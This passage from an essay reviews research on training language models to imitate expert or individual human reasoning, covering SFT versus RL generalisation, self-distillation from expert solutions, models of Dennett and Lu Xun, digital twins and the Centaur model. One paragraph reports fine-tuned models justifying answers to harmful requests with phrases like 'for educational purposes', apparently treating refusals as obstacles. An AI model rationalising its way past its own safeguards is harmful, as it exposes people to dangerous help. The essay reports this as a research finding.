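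The paraphrasing result suggests that a developer who cares more about the physician's reasoning than his prose might make his letters easier to learn from by putting them into plain modern English. But a modern model would do the paraphrasing, and it might modernise some of his ideas as well as his sentences.

### Expert solutions as training data

The human solutions in these experiments came from contest-trained volunteers and standard collections. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) explain why plain imitation also fails when real experts write solutions to problems that the model can't solve at all. A model that copies these solutions learns to skip steps, because experts write for human readers and omit steps that a reader can fill in but that the model needs to get from one line to the next. Experts also leave out their search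 for the solution, including the dead ends and corrections.

Their remedy is to have the model rewrite each solution in its own way of working before it trains on it. For models that already reason at length, this goes as follows:

1. Take two copies of the model. Give one only the problem, and give the other the problem and the expert's solution.
2. Let the first copy propose each token. Keep the token if the second copy also finds it likely enough. Otherwise let the second copy choose.
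3. Train the model on the finished traces, with a penalty for bluffing.

The penalty is there because a model that has seen the answer can be tempted to force its way to it with a bad argument. Mendes and colleagues use a third copy as an example of this fault. It sees only a bare list of the solution's intermediate results, so it tends to leap from one to the next. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{T}}\big)\;-\;\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{NR}}\big)\Big]$$

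where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two predictions of the next token are. $M_\theta$ is the model in training, $M_{\mathrm{T}}$ is the copy that sees the whole solution, $M_{\mathrm{NR}}$ is the copy that sees only the list, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pulls the model towards the well-informed copy and the second pushes it away from the bluffer.

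The procedure is related to DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator repeatedly corrects the model. Here a copy of the model, given the demonstrator's solution, makes the corrections instead, so the demonstrator doesn't need to be available.

The training set for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 417 contest problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts, with solutions from an online community. Training directly on those solutions made the model worse. RL on the same problems also made it less likely to solve a problem even once in many attempts, because it succeeded so rarely that it overfitted to a few lucky answers. Training on the rewritten solutions improved it, including on contests harder than the training set. Two newer reasoning models were trained on 669 olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Across the experiments, the share of problems solved at least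 once in 128 attempts rose by up to 31%, and the reasoning models could match their old results with about half as many tokens.

The evidence that this carried over to other fields is weaker than Mendes and colleagues suggest. They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a single attempt, the first model went from 34.1% to 35.1%, and a reasoning model with the largest allowance of tokens went from 55.1% to 54.7%. The reasoning models gained a few points when they had 128 attempts, but each question has only four possible answers, so 128 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. These results suggest only that training on mathematics did not harm the models' performance in science.

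Chen's proofs are the closest thing in these experiments to a record of one chosen expert, and the method has the model supply whatever he left out. That is safe enough in mathematics, where a missing step is either valid or not. The physician's letter on inoculation may also leave out half of his reasons. A model's rewrite might be better training data, but it would be a less faithful record of his thinking, because the model would fill the gaps with reasons from its own pretraining and nobody could check whether they were his.

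### SFT, RL and unfamiliar tasks

Most of the scores so far come from new problems of a familiar type. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of the task between training and testing. In one test, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

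Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model further with either SFT or RL. Under new rules, RL improved the model's performance and SFT worsened it, in both the text and picture versions of the tasks. In the text version of the city task, the share of correct steps under the new rule rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. In the card game, it rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with SFT. They still needed SFT before RL, because without it the model's output was too irregular for RL to work with.

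Later experiments have considerably narrowed the conditions under which the slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises" holds. If it held generally, it would be a problem for anyone who wants to train on exemplars.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of puzzles. When the researchers renamed the moves as numbers or letters in the prompt, it solved none. They then kept the renamed prompt but marked the answers by the old names, and the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt because they never changed during training.

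They fixed this by using a different set of random words for the moves in each training example. Success with unseen names then rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. This change alone did not help with harder puzzles, which also required training on reasoning traces. On a larger board with two boxes, the Qwen model solved 19% of puzzles after training on answers alone, 40% after training on traces with varied prompts, and 10% after RL. With card values absent from its training data, the corresponding scores were 2%, 84% and 69%. RL scored higher than SFT on traces with varied prompts in only one test, the five-card game with a Llama model, by 37% to 23%.

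These results may understate what RL can do, since it brought the Llama model to only 43% even on the Sokoban puzzles it had trained on, where SFT reached 99%. Lin and colleagues also tested only two tasks. But their diagnosis of the original failure is convincing, because the same model went from 0% to 93% when only the marking changed.

The physician's letters have fixed parts of this kind too. In every letter, nobody has seen a bacterium and the patient lives within a day's ride. A model trained on the letters could learn to assume both, even when the prompt describes a modern hospital. Lin and colleagues could vary their prompts because they knew the right move under any naming scheme. To vary the letters in the same way, a developer would have to know what the physician would have written in other circumstances, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

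A later reply found that SFT can also look worse than it is when training stops too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces written by a larger model, then tested them on code, science and other subjects. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had improved a lot, but some of the other scores had barely moved or had dropped, as earlier studies had reported. After eight passes, most of those scores had recovered and risen above the base model's level. Answers became very long during the dip and then shorter again, which suggests that the models first learned to produce long-winded text that resembled reasoning and only later learned to reason.

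Repetition helped more than variety. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through all 20,480. This is mildly encouraging for someone with a small archive, although 2,500 long traces are far more than most people leave behind.

The kind of trace mattered even more. These are the results for a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters:

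| Training data | Contest maths (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long machine traces on mathematics | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, with only the final write-up | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
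| Long machine traces on the Countdown game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The last row is the best evidence in this group of experiments for the hope behind exemplars. Countdown is a toy game that needs only basic arithmetic, so its traces contain almost no knowledge, but they do show how to try something, check it, and go back if it fails. A model trained on these traces became better at science and programming. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can learn a procedure in one subject and use it in others.

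But the Qwen3 models may have already learned the procedure in pretraining, which included a lot of reasoning-heavy text, according to Lin and colleagues. The game may only have prompted them to use it. InternLM2.5-20B, an older model that started with weaker reasoning, made only marginal gains in mathematics from the same traces. Model size also mattered. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test when trained on the mathematics traces, even after long training. Ren and colleagues think weak models copy the length of the traces but not the method.

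Training on the human solutions gave the worst results on all four tests in the table. But those solutions were a poor sample of human reasoning, because they were short, of mixed quality, and often missing steps. The comparison shows how much bad demonstrations can hurt a model's performance, but it is weak evidence of how well training on careful human reasoning would work.

The models trained on long mathematical traces also became more willing to answer harmful requests, although the training data contained nothing harmful. In 67.3% of their responses to such requests, they used phrases like "for educational purposes" to justify answering. The share was 31.0% after training on the final write-ups alone and 6.3% in the base model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to persist until it found a way past an obstacle, and that it now treated a refusal as an obstacle. Training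 on the reasoning of someone chosen for his persistence might have the same effect.

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five of their reasoning tests, but they don't claim it is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of compute and RL depends heavily on how the reward is set up.

Earlier comparisons also gave RL and SFT unequal amounts of data. *Rethinking “RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes”* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a set-up in which the model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem during RL but saw one correct solution per problem during SFT. On twelve tests outside mathematics, RL raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one solution per problem fell short of that, whether the solutions came from a stronger model or from the model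 that RL had just trained. SFT did roughly as well as RL when it used the same number of solutions, about 138,000, of which about 98,000 were wrong. It did better than RL when nine tenths of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and one tenth from the stronger model.

Part of the original gap may have had little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, the model trained on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, while blind guessing would score about 10%. The model probably gave its answers in a form that the marking program didn't recognise, and the low score pulled down its average.

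Hou and colleagues think the extra solutions help because they include rare methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Models trained on more solutions used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them.

They also prove a version of this for a very simple network after one training step. Suppose each question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by its own method, and only one of the methods works in the test. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the network learns all the methods about equally well. SFT follows the proportions in the demonstrations. If the methods needed in the test each make up at most $1/K$ of the demonstrations for a question, the SFT-trained network answers correctly at most half the time. It is sure to do well only on methods that make up at least $1/\log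 K$ of the demonstrations. For $K = 100$, these thresholds are 1% and about 22%.

A real pretrained model is far more complicated, but the result suggests a problem with imitating personal archives. The physician's letter about inoculation might be the only one out of 300 in which he considers something truly new. It would be the most useful letter for the embryo question, but imitation gives it the least weight.

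These replies don't show that Chu and colleagues were wrong about their own experiment. SFT fails on changed tasks if the demonstrations contain only answers, the instructions never vary, or training stops early, but it can match RL if the demonstrations are long, sound and varied, training lasts long enough, and the base model is strong. The disagreement isn't quite over, at least for models that also handle images. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still starts from the premise that RL generalizes better in such models, although it too looks for the cause in the data and tries to close the gap by filtering them.

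In the two replies where SFT did as well as RL, it had the products of RL to imitate. Lin and colleagues got their traces from a model they had first trained by RL on the same game. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, most of the solutions came from a model trained by RL on the same problems. The physician left no comparable traces to imitate.

### Teachers that are equally right

If demonstrations differ so much in value, developers need a way to choose a teacher, and how often a teacher is right is a poor guide. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected about 500,000 mathematics problems and had two models of comparable ability, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, solve them. They kept only traces with correct answers, then trained four base models on each teacher's traces.

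Models trained on reasoning traces from gpt-oss-120b scored higher in every comparison than those trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6% with gpt-oss-120b's traces and 49.5% with DeepSeek-R1's. For Llama3.1-8B, the scores were 50.5% and 29.5%. Training for longer and allowing longer answers did not eliminate the difference.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how the two models reason. DeepSeek-R1 keeps starting on new ideas without following them far, while gpt-oss-120b pursues one line of deduction in depth. The students picked up these habits, and those of DeepSeek-R1 often got lost in side branches. When Li and colleagues deleted random steps from the traces, the students of gpt-oss-120b performed much worse but those of DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, which implies that many of DeepSeek-R1's steps were unnecessary. Removing the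 traces that branched the most improved its students by 3.6% on average.

This supports Leong's view that the choice of exemplar shapes how the model reasons on new problems. It also makes the choice harder, because both teachers were right on every problem in the training set, and only training the students revealed which teacher was better to learn from. A laboratory choosing between two wise people would probably rely on their reputations, which mostly reflect how their judgements turned out rather than how well a model would learn from their reasoning.

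DeepSeek-R1's traces were also much easier for the students to fit, with training error settling at 0.2 to 0.3, against about 0.6 for the other set. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best traces are those closest to the model's own writing. Closeness may matter when the alternative is a terse human solution, but not when both teachers are models that write at length.

It is also unclear how much searching a good trace should show. Ren and colleagues found that backtracking in Countdown traces helped on other subjects, while Li and colleagues found that constant branching hurt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports a similar split over length. Most studies favour longer traces, but one finds that accuracy rises and then falls as traces grow, and that the best length is greater for hard tasks and smaller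 for more capable models. The best way to write out reasoning may therefore depend on which model is being trained on it.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Except for LIMA, these experiments train on mathematics, code, puzzles or navigation, where a program can check the answer. Researchers use that check to filter out bad traces, reward attempts in RL and score the finished model. A program can't check advice about gene editing in this way, so experiments that train on ethical reasoning need other measures.

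The tests cover a similarly limited range of new situations. Harder contests and renamed moves pose new questions in a familiar field, while going from mathematics to science or programming changes the field. No test gives a model a question from a later period than its demonstrations, and none poses a case that the teacher's own concepts can't settle. Science and programming questions also have right answers that don't depend on the teacher. A student can reach them without reasoning as the teacher would, so a high score shows that the student reasons well but not whether it reasons like the teacher.

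AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, but these successes can't show how much imitating human work contributed, because the systems also used RL. Mendes and colleagues point out that large reasoning models get their ability mainly from RL on problems with checkable answers. Their own experiment with the smaller model comes closer to isolating the effect of imitation, because that model had no such RL and learned from solutions that people had written. It became better at contest mathematics, and its single-attempt score in science rose by one point.

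## Experiments that copy particular people

To test whether a model reasons like the person it was trained to copy, researchers need questions on which sensible people disagree, and they need to know how that person would answer them. If the person is alive, researchers can ask them.

### A language model of Daniel Dennett

In 2022 the philosopher Daniel Dennett, known for his books on consciousness and free will, agreed to let a team imitate him with a language model. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. The texts came to about three million tokens, and training made four passes through them.

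The team asked Dennett ten questions on themes from his work, such as free will, God and the nature of the self. His answers were 40 to 122 words long, and he wrote them before the model produced any. The team then gave the model the same questions, as if an interviewer were asking Dennett, and collected four answers to each of about the same length as his. They did not select answers for quality, but they discarded those that were too short and two others, one because it described Dennett's view in the third person and one because it might cause offence.

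Then 425 people tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. They also rated how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, on a scale of 1 to 5. Most of the paid participants had never heard of him, so they judged which answer came from a real philosopher instead.

| Group | People | Correct choices | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
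| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Paid participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Random guessing would give 20%. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts, most of whom had read over a thousand pages of Dennett, to reach at least 80%.

The 51% figure makes the model look better than it was, because experts chose among four machine answers and only one by Dennett. On average, an expert was about four times as likely to choose Dennett's answer as any particular machine answer. If those odds held in a choice between one machine answer and Dennett's, the expert would be right about 80% of the time. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and would probably fool more readers. But even if experts could not tell the answers apart, that would not show that a model reasons about new problems as Dennett did.

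One reason is that the experts relied on the same record that the model had learned from. When asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they can't act on them. Only 5 of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose one of the model's answers, which credited some existing robots with beliefs. Dennett's reply had seemed at odds with his early work, which appears more willing to attribute beliefs to machines. He later told the team that he wished he had added a sentence, since he regarded chess computers as agents of a very limited kind. So the experts who chose the model's answer had good grounds, because it fitted the record better than Dennett's own. On a subject that Dennett had never written about, the experts would have had much less to judge by.

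The model's answers were also inconsistent with each other. According to another answer to the robot question, building such a machine would be very difficult, and the speaker knew of nobody working on it. Dennett could not have held both views, but the test credited the model whenever any of its four answers appealed to a reader.

On free will, the most popular choice was again a machine answer, which began by distinguishing several types of freedom. Schwitzgebel and colleagues call this a standard talking point of compatibilists, who think that people can have free will even if physical forces determine everything they do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, but many other philosophers share that view. The answer suggests that the model could reproduce the general position Dennett held, which falls well short of showing that it could predict what he in particular would say.

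The team showed that the model was writing new text, since its answers shared only 21 strings of six or more words with the training texts, mostly stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". But the new text was about problems that Dennett had discussed for decades, which is the mildest kind of new situation. The study also did not compare the model with plain GPT-3 given the same prompts. Dennett was famous enough for pretraining to have covered his views, so without that comparison nobody can tell how much the fine-tuning contributed.

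One of the model's worst answers described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts gave it 1.20 out of 5, while the paid participants gave it 3.59, which is higher than their average for Dennett's real answers. People who consult such a model because they don't know the exemplar's work are poorly equipped to notice when its answers stop resembling his.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues say their experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine at length. They assume the experts would have recognised the model in an extended conversation. Follow-up questions would also have tested reasoning more directly, because a judge could have asked why the first answer was right and whether it still held in a harder case.

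### A model of Lu Xun

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Profile*, tried to copy an author's thinking as well as his style. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 638 essays by Lu Xun, a Chinese writer known for his social and cultural criticism.

The model first learned to predict the text of the essays and of third-person versions of them. Where Lu Xun writes that comparison is the best thing, for example, the third-person version says that Lu Xun discusses the importance of comparison. These versions were meant to teach the model that the opinions were Lu Xun's. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote three kinds of exercises for the model, about three of each kind per essay: multiple-choice questions about Lu Xun's views, open questions to answer in his voice, and plain sentences to rewrite in his style. The team kept a tenth of the exercises for the test and used another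 language model, DeepSeek-V3, to grade the written answers.

| Model | Multiple choice | Content of answers (1–5) | Style of answers (1–5) | Style match in rewriting (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7% | 2.83 | 2.82 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 3.21 | 2.54 | 0.47 |
| Lu Xun model | 88.0% | 3.21 | 2.89 | 0.94 |

The trained model improved most at rewriting sentences. It only matched GPT-4o, which had no special training on Lu Xun, on the content of its answers, although two human graders with literary expertise scored the trained model higher, 3.76 to 3.49. Before training, Qwen2.5 could already answer most of the multiple-choice questions, and training removed slightly less than half of its errors.

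None of these tests went beyond the author's recorded views. Wang and colleagues modelled the questions on reading comprehension exams and required them to rest directly on an essay, "avoiding any extrapolation". One question asks why literature in China has not changed much. The correct answer is that China has had no real revolution or progress, which is what Lu Xun argues in the essay. GPT-4o's answer was the influence of old-fashioned writers, a plausible guess for anyone who hasn't read the essay. The trained model was trained on the essay, so its score is evidence that it can retrieve and apply what Lu Xun wrote, which is useful to a student of literature, but not that it could work out his opinion on anything else. Wang and colleagues list reasoning and long-term consistency of beliefs among the things they did not explore.

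Wang and colleagues could have run a harder test by withholding one of the 17 collections the essays come from and asking the model what Lu Xun argues in it. Even then, Qwen2.5 might have seen the withheld essays in pretraining, since they accept that general models may have read his work. The most attractive people to copy tend to be famous, and it is hard to keep any part of a famous person's record out of a model's training data.

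### Digital twins and the typical person

Ordinary people don't have this problem, since few web pages discuss their opinions. Researchers who study "digital twins" try to make a language model answer a survey as one such person would. They mostly put information about the person into the prompt rather than fine-tuning the model, so this is not strictly imitation learning. But the real person has filled in the same survey, so researchers can score the twin against that person's answers instead of asking readers whether it sounds right.

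In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) used the Facebook posts of 125 people who had also taken a personality test. Language models read a person's posts and completed a 60-item questionnaire as that person. The team turned the answers into scores from 1 to 5 for five traits, including openness to experience, and compared them with the person's real scores.

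On openness, GPT-4 with a person's posts did no better than giving everyone the group's average score would. GPT-4 missed by 0.50 points on average. The real scores had a standard deviation of 0.62, so if they followed a normal distribution, guessing the group's average would miss by about $0.62\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.49$. GPT-4 did beat a random draw from the scores of a large population sample, which missed by 0.68, but a random draw is easy to beat. Two of the smaller models missed by only 0.47 without any posts to read.

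GPT-4's errors also varied with people's openness scores. It missed by about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores, about 0.4 for the middle half, and about 1.1 for the lowest quarter, which was worse than the random draw. Di Cursi and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their comparisons. The models did best on people near the middle of a trait and often made unusual people seem closer to the middle than they were.

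Reading the posts helped in some cases. The clearest gain was Llama's on agreeableness, where its error fell from 1.33 to 0.68, although a random draw would have had an error of 0.75. Longer extracts from a person's posts did not consistently improve the results. When the team gave the models a person's trait scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 could answer the questionnaire to match those scores on extraversion and neuroticism, but the smaller models mostly could not. So part of the smaller models' difficulty was in acting on a known personality, separate from inferring one.

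These were old models, and the posts averaged under 900 words per person, which is weak evidence of a person's character. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and gave them people's earlier survey answers. Over 17 tasks, these digital twins were between 68% and 72% accurate overall.

Zhang and Ma's correlations show where this accuracy came from. Within each person, the correlations between the person's answers and their twin's across the questions in a task were medium to large. A twin can score well on this measure by agreeing with the statements that people in general agree with. Correlations across people on a single question are high only if the twins of people who gave unusually high answers also give high ones, which requires the twins to reflect how individuals differ. Most of these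 correlations were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

The twins were also too rational. One task tests whether people make the choice most likely to be correct every time. 30% of people do, but all the models did. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but the twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a figure. When the researchers mentioned an arbitrary number, which tends to sway people's estimates, and then asked how many African countries there are, most twins gave the correct figure of 54.

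A model's own competence replaces the person's judgement without any sign of the change. Some of this may be welcome, since nobody would want an adviser to copy the physician's mistakes in arithmetic. But on the gene-editing question, a user could not tell whether an answer that differed from what the physician would have thought was a correction or just the base model's opinion.

Zhang and Ma used surveys from several waves of the COVID-19 pandemic and varied what the prompt contained about the date and recent events. The twins usually identified the period, but their predictions became no more accurate. This matters when a model is used in a later period, because identifying the period is evidently not enough to make a twin respond as a person at that time did.

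In Zhang and Ma's tests on personality, twins given all of a person's other answers, or only those most relevant to personality, came closer to the real person than twins given only age, sex and similar facts. So the models do pick up some individual differences. But a laboratory would choose a wise person as an exemplar precisely because that person is not typical, so the models' pull towards the typical person is still a serious problem.

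### Centaur and its critics

A much larger project tried to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The transcripts describe in ordinary language what each participant read and did, for example which of two slot machines someone chose and what it paid. The team then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101. They used a LoRA adapter and counted only errors in predicting the participants' choices.

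Centaur is not a copy of any one person. It reads the choices that someone has made so far in an experiment and predicts the next one, so it can adapt to a person's habits within a session, but it starts from what people in general do. Binz and colleagues tested it on participants they had kept out of training, then on experiments that differed from the training set by increasing amounts. They report the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people really made. Converted back into a typical probability, the results are as follows:

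| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

In the second test, participants flew on magic carpets, while in the training data they had travelled by spaceship to find treasure on other planets. The third test differs less from the training data than it seems to, because Psych-101 already contained tasks with more than three options. The logic questions, based on an American law school entrance test, were a new domain because the team had left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Fine-tuning on choices in other domains improved predictions here too, but the predictions remained poor. Centaur also predicted choices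 in six further kinds of experiment, including one on moral decisions.

The team also ran Centaur through three experiments in which it built on its own earlier choices, so errors could compound. In a game that tests how people explore two options, it scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. In another task, it reproduced the mixture of learning strategies found among participants. These results are a success for a model of a population, but this would be too weak a test for a copy of one person, because a model can produce the right proportion of cautious and bold players without correctly predicting which kind any given person is.

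In the most relevant criticism of Centaur, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu measured separately what the model learns from the task and what it learns from a participant's earlier choices. They found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, which is the copycat problem from the theory of imitation. On some tasks, Centaur beat the specialised models even without a task description. On others, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

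Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. They made three changes:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round.
- They deleted everything except the bare choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time.

Centaur still predicted the participants better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions, and also when it was told to choose J. When it saw only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

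The result with the instruction to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems. The choices listed after the instruction came from real participants, who had never seen it and often pressed other keys. Centaur had to predict what those participants did, and after a few rounds the best prediction is that they will keep choosing without regard to the instruction. The test with bare choices is more damaging, because on two tasks Centaur beat purpose-built models using only the sequence of letters. But Centaur predicted people better with the original text than under any of the three changes, so it was using the task to some extent, as Liu and Ding acknowledge. Live Science sought a response from the team behind Centaur for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received none by publication.

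The shortcut would matter a great deal for a model that copies an exemplar. A user who asks the physician's model about embryos can give it only the question, not a sequence of the physician's earlier choices about embryos. Centaur's score without the choice history is therefore the better guide to how such a model would do, and Xie and Zhu found that on some tasks Centaur did worst without that history.

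The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and co-authors object on other grounds in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, that it lacks the most basic limits of human thought, and that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. O'Grady (2025) reported on the dispute for *Science* in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*. According to the article, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and it gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to be fast. Bowers concludes that nobody can trust the model outside its training data.

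*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, traces the memory result to the model's design. A language model can consult its whole input, while people can hold only three or four items in mind at once, and nothing in the model makes older items fade. Superhuman memory would not make an adviser worse, but it should worry a developer that Centaur did not acquire so basic a human limit from fitting millions of human choices. If it can fail to learn a limit that everyone shares, it could easily fail to learn a single person's habits when his recorded choices don't happen to reveal them.

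*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the related point that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. Binz and colleagues had tried to show that Centaur is specifically human with a study of economic games, in which it predicted people's responses correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35%. This shows that training on human choices led the model to predict human-like behavior, but the same training on the artificial player's choices might have let it predict that player just as well.

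Someone who only wants advice might reasonably not care whether a model explains how the physician thinks, as long as it reliably predicts what he would recommend in new cases. But a correct account of his thinking would give some reason to trust predictions about untested cases. Without it, users can rely only on tests, and the tests so far closely resemble laboratory experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which trains smaller models on Psych-101, notes that nobody has tested whether these models extrapolate to conditions with more extreme outcomes than any in the data.

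Newer data may help models copy individuals. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a successor dataset with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. It records people's ages, nationalities and questionnaire answers, so a model can use more than a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. If training a model to be an assistant makes it less like people, which is the finding in the paper's title, a developer following Leong's proposal to fine-tune a model on each wise person has a reason to start from a base model.

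### Predicting where a person departs from the average

A copy of a person should know more about that person than a good guess about people like them. The fair test is therefore whether it can predict where the person departs from the average, on questions that the record doesn't answer. Suppose that the person answers a set of such questions on a numerical scale. A simple score is

$$S \;=\; 1 - \frac{\sum_{q} (\hat{y}_q - y_q)^2}{\sum_{q} (\bar{y}_q - y_q)^2}$$

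where $y_q$ is the person's real answer to question $q$, $\hat{y}_q$ is the copy's answer, and $\bar{y}_q$ is the average answer of a comparison group. A perfect copy scores 1. A copy that only returns the group's average scores 0, however small its errors are, and one that invents differences the person doesn't have can score below 0.

For example, suppose the group's average answers to four questions are 3, 4, 2 and 4, and the person answers 3, 4, 2 and 1. A copy that repeats the averages matches the person on three of the four questions but scores 0. A copy that answers 3, 4, 3 and 2 matches on only two but scores 0.78, because its last answer is much closer to the person's than the group's average is.

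The choice of comparison group matters as much as the formula. If a developer compared the physician with modern people, a model of any eighteenth-century doctor would score well, because the physician shared most of his differences from modern people with his colleagues. The group should be other physicians of his time. For Dennett, it should be philosophers with similar views, so that the model gets no credit for a standard compatibilist answer. The Dennett team had most of what such a test needs, since Dennett wrote his answers before the model did. They would also have needed answers from a few philosophers who shared his views, and judges to compare the positions taken instead of guessing who wrote each answer.

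Even a perfect copy might not reach 1, because people answer differently on different days. Dennett, for example, wanted to amend one of his ten answers within months. Asking a living person the same questions twice would show how closely their two sets of answers match, and a model shouldn't be expected to match them more closely than that.

Some recent work is moving in this direction. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) includes a test in which a model has to fill in hidden facts about a blogger's experiences, preferences and behaviour. None of the bloggers in the test appear in the training data, so the model can't have memorised them. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) comes closer. It uses data from people who each completed several kinds of task, and tests predictions of a person's choices both within a task and across tasks. The tasks include gambles, and people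 varied widely in how often they took the riskier option, so there were differences to predict. A model that could predict how someone would gamble from their behaviour in a learning task would have found something about the person beyond their habits in one game. But these are short laboratory tasks, very different from judgements about how to live or what to permit.

Chess would allow a very clean version of the test. A board position is fully defined, so a program can check whether a player has faced it before. Players of the same strength could serve as the comparison group, and a strong chess engine can rate each move. A researcher could then test whether a model trained on one player's games predicts that player's unusual moves in unfamiliar positions, separately from how well it plays. Most unfamiliar positions would be new questions in a familiar field. Games that start with the pieces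 shuffled would be a harder case, because the player's knowledge of openings would no longer help.

The best available test for the physician model is to withhold his letter on smallpox inoculation, and every other passage where he mentions it, and train on the rest. The developer would then ask the model what he thought of inoculation and compare its answer with his letter and with what his colleagues wrote. If most of them opposed the practice and he cautiously supported it, a model that predicted both his support and his reasons for it would have passed a meaningful test. But a modern base model has also been trained on later accounts of the dispute, so it might predict his support only because those accounts report that inoculation saved lives.

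## Experiments that change whose example is followed

The models of Dennett and Lu Xun learned from hundreds of texts and were tested mostly on questions the two men had already written about. Much smaller sets of examples have changed how models behave on subjects the examples don't cover. These sets contain only answers that a certain kind of person would give, without naming anyone to imitate.

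### Bird names and biographical facts

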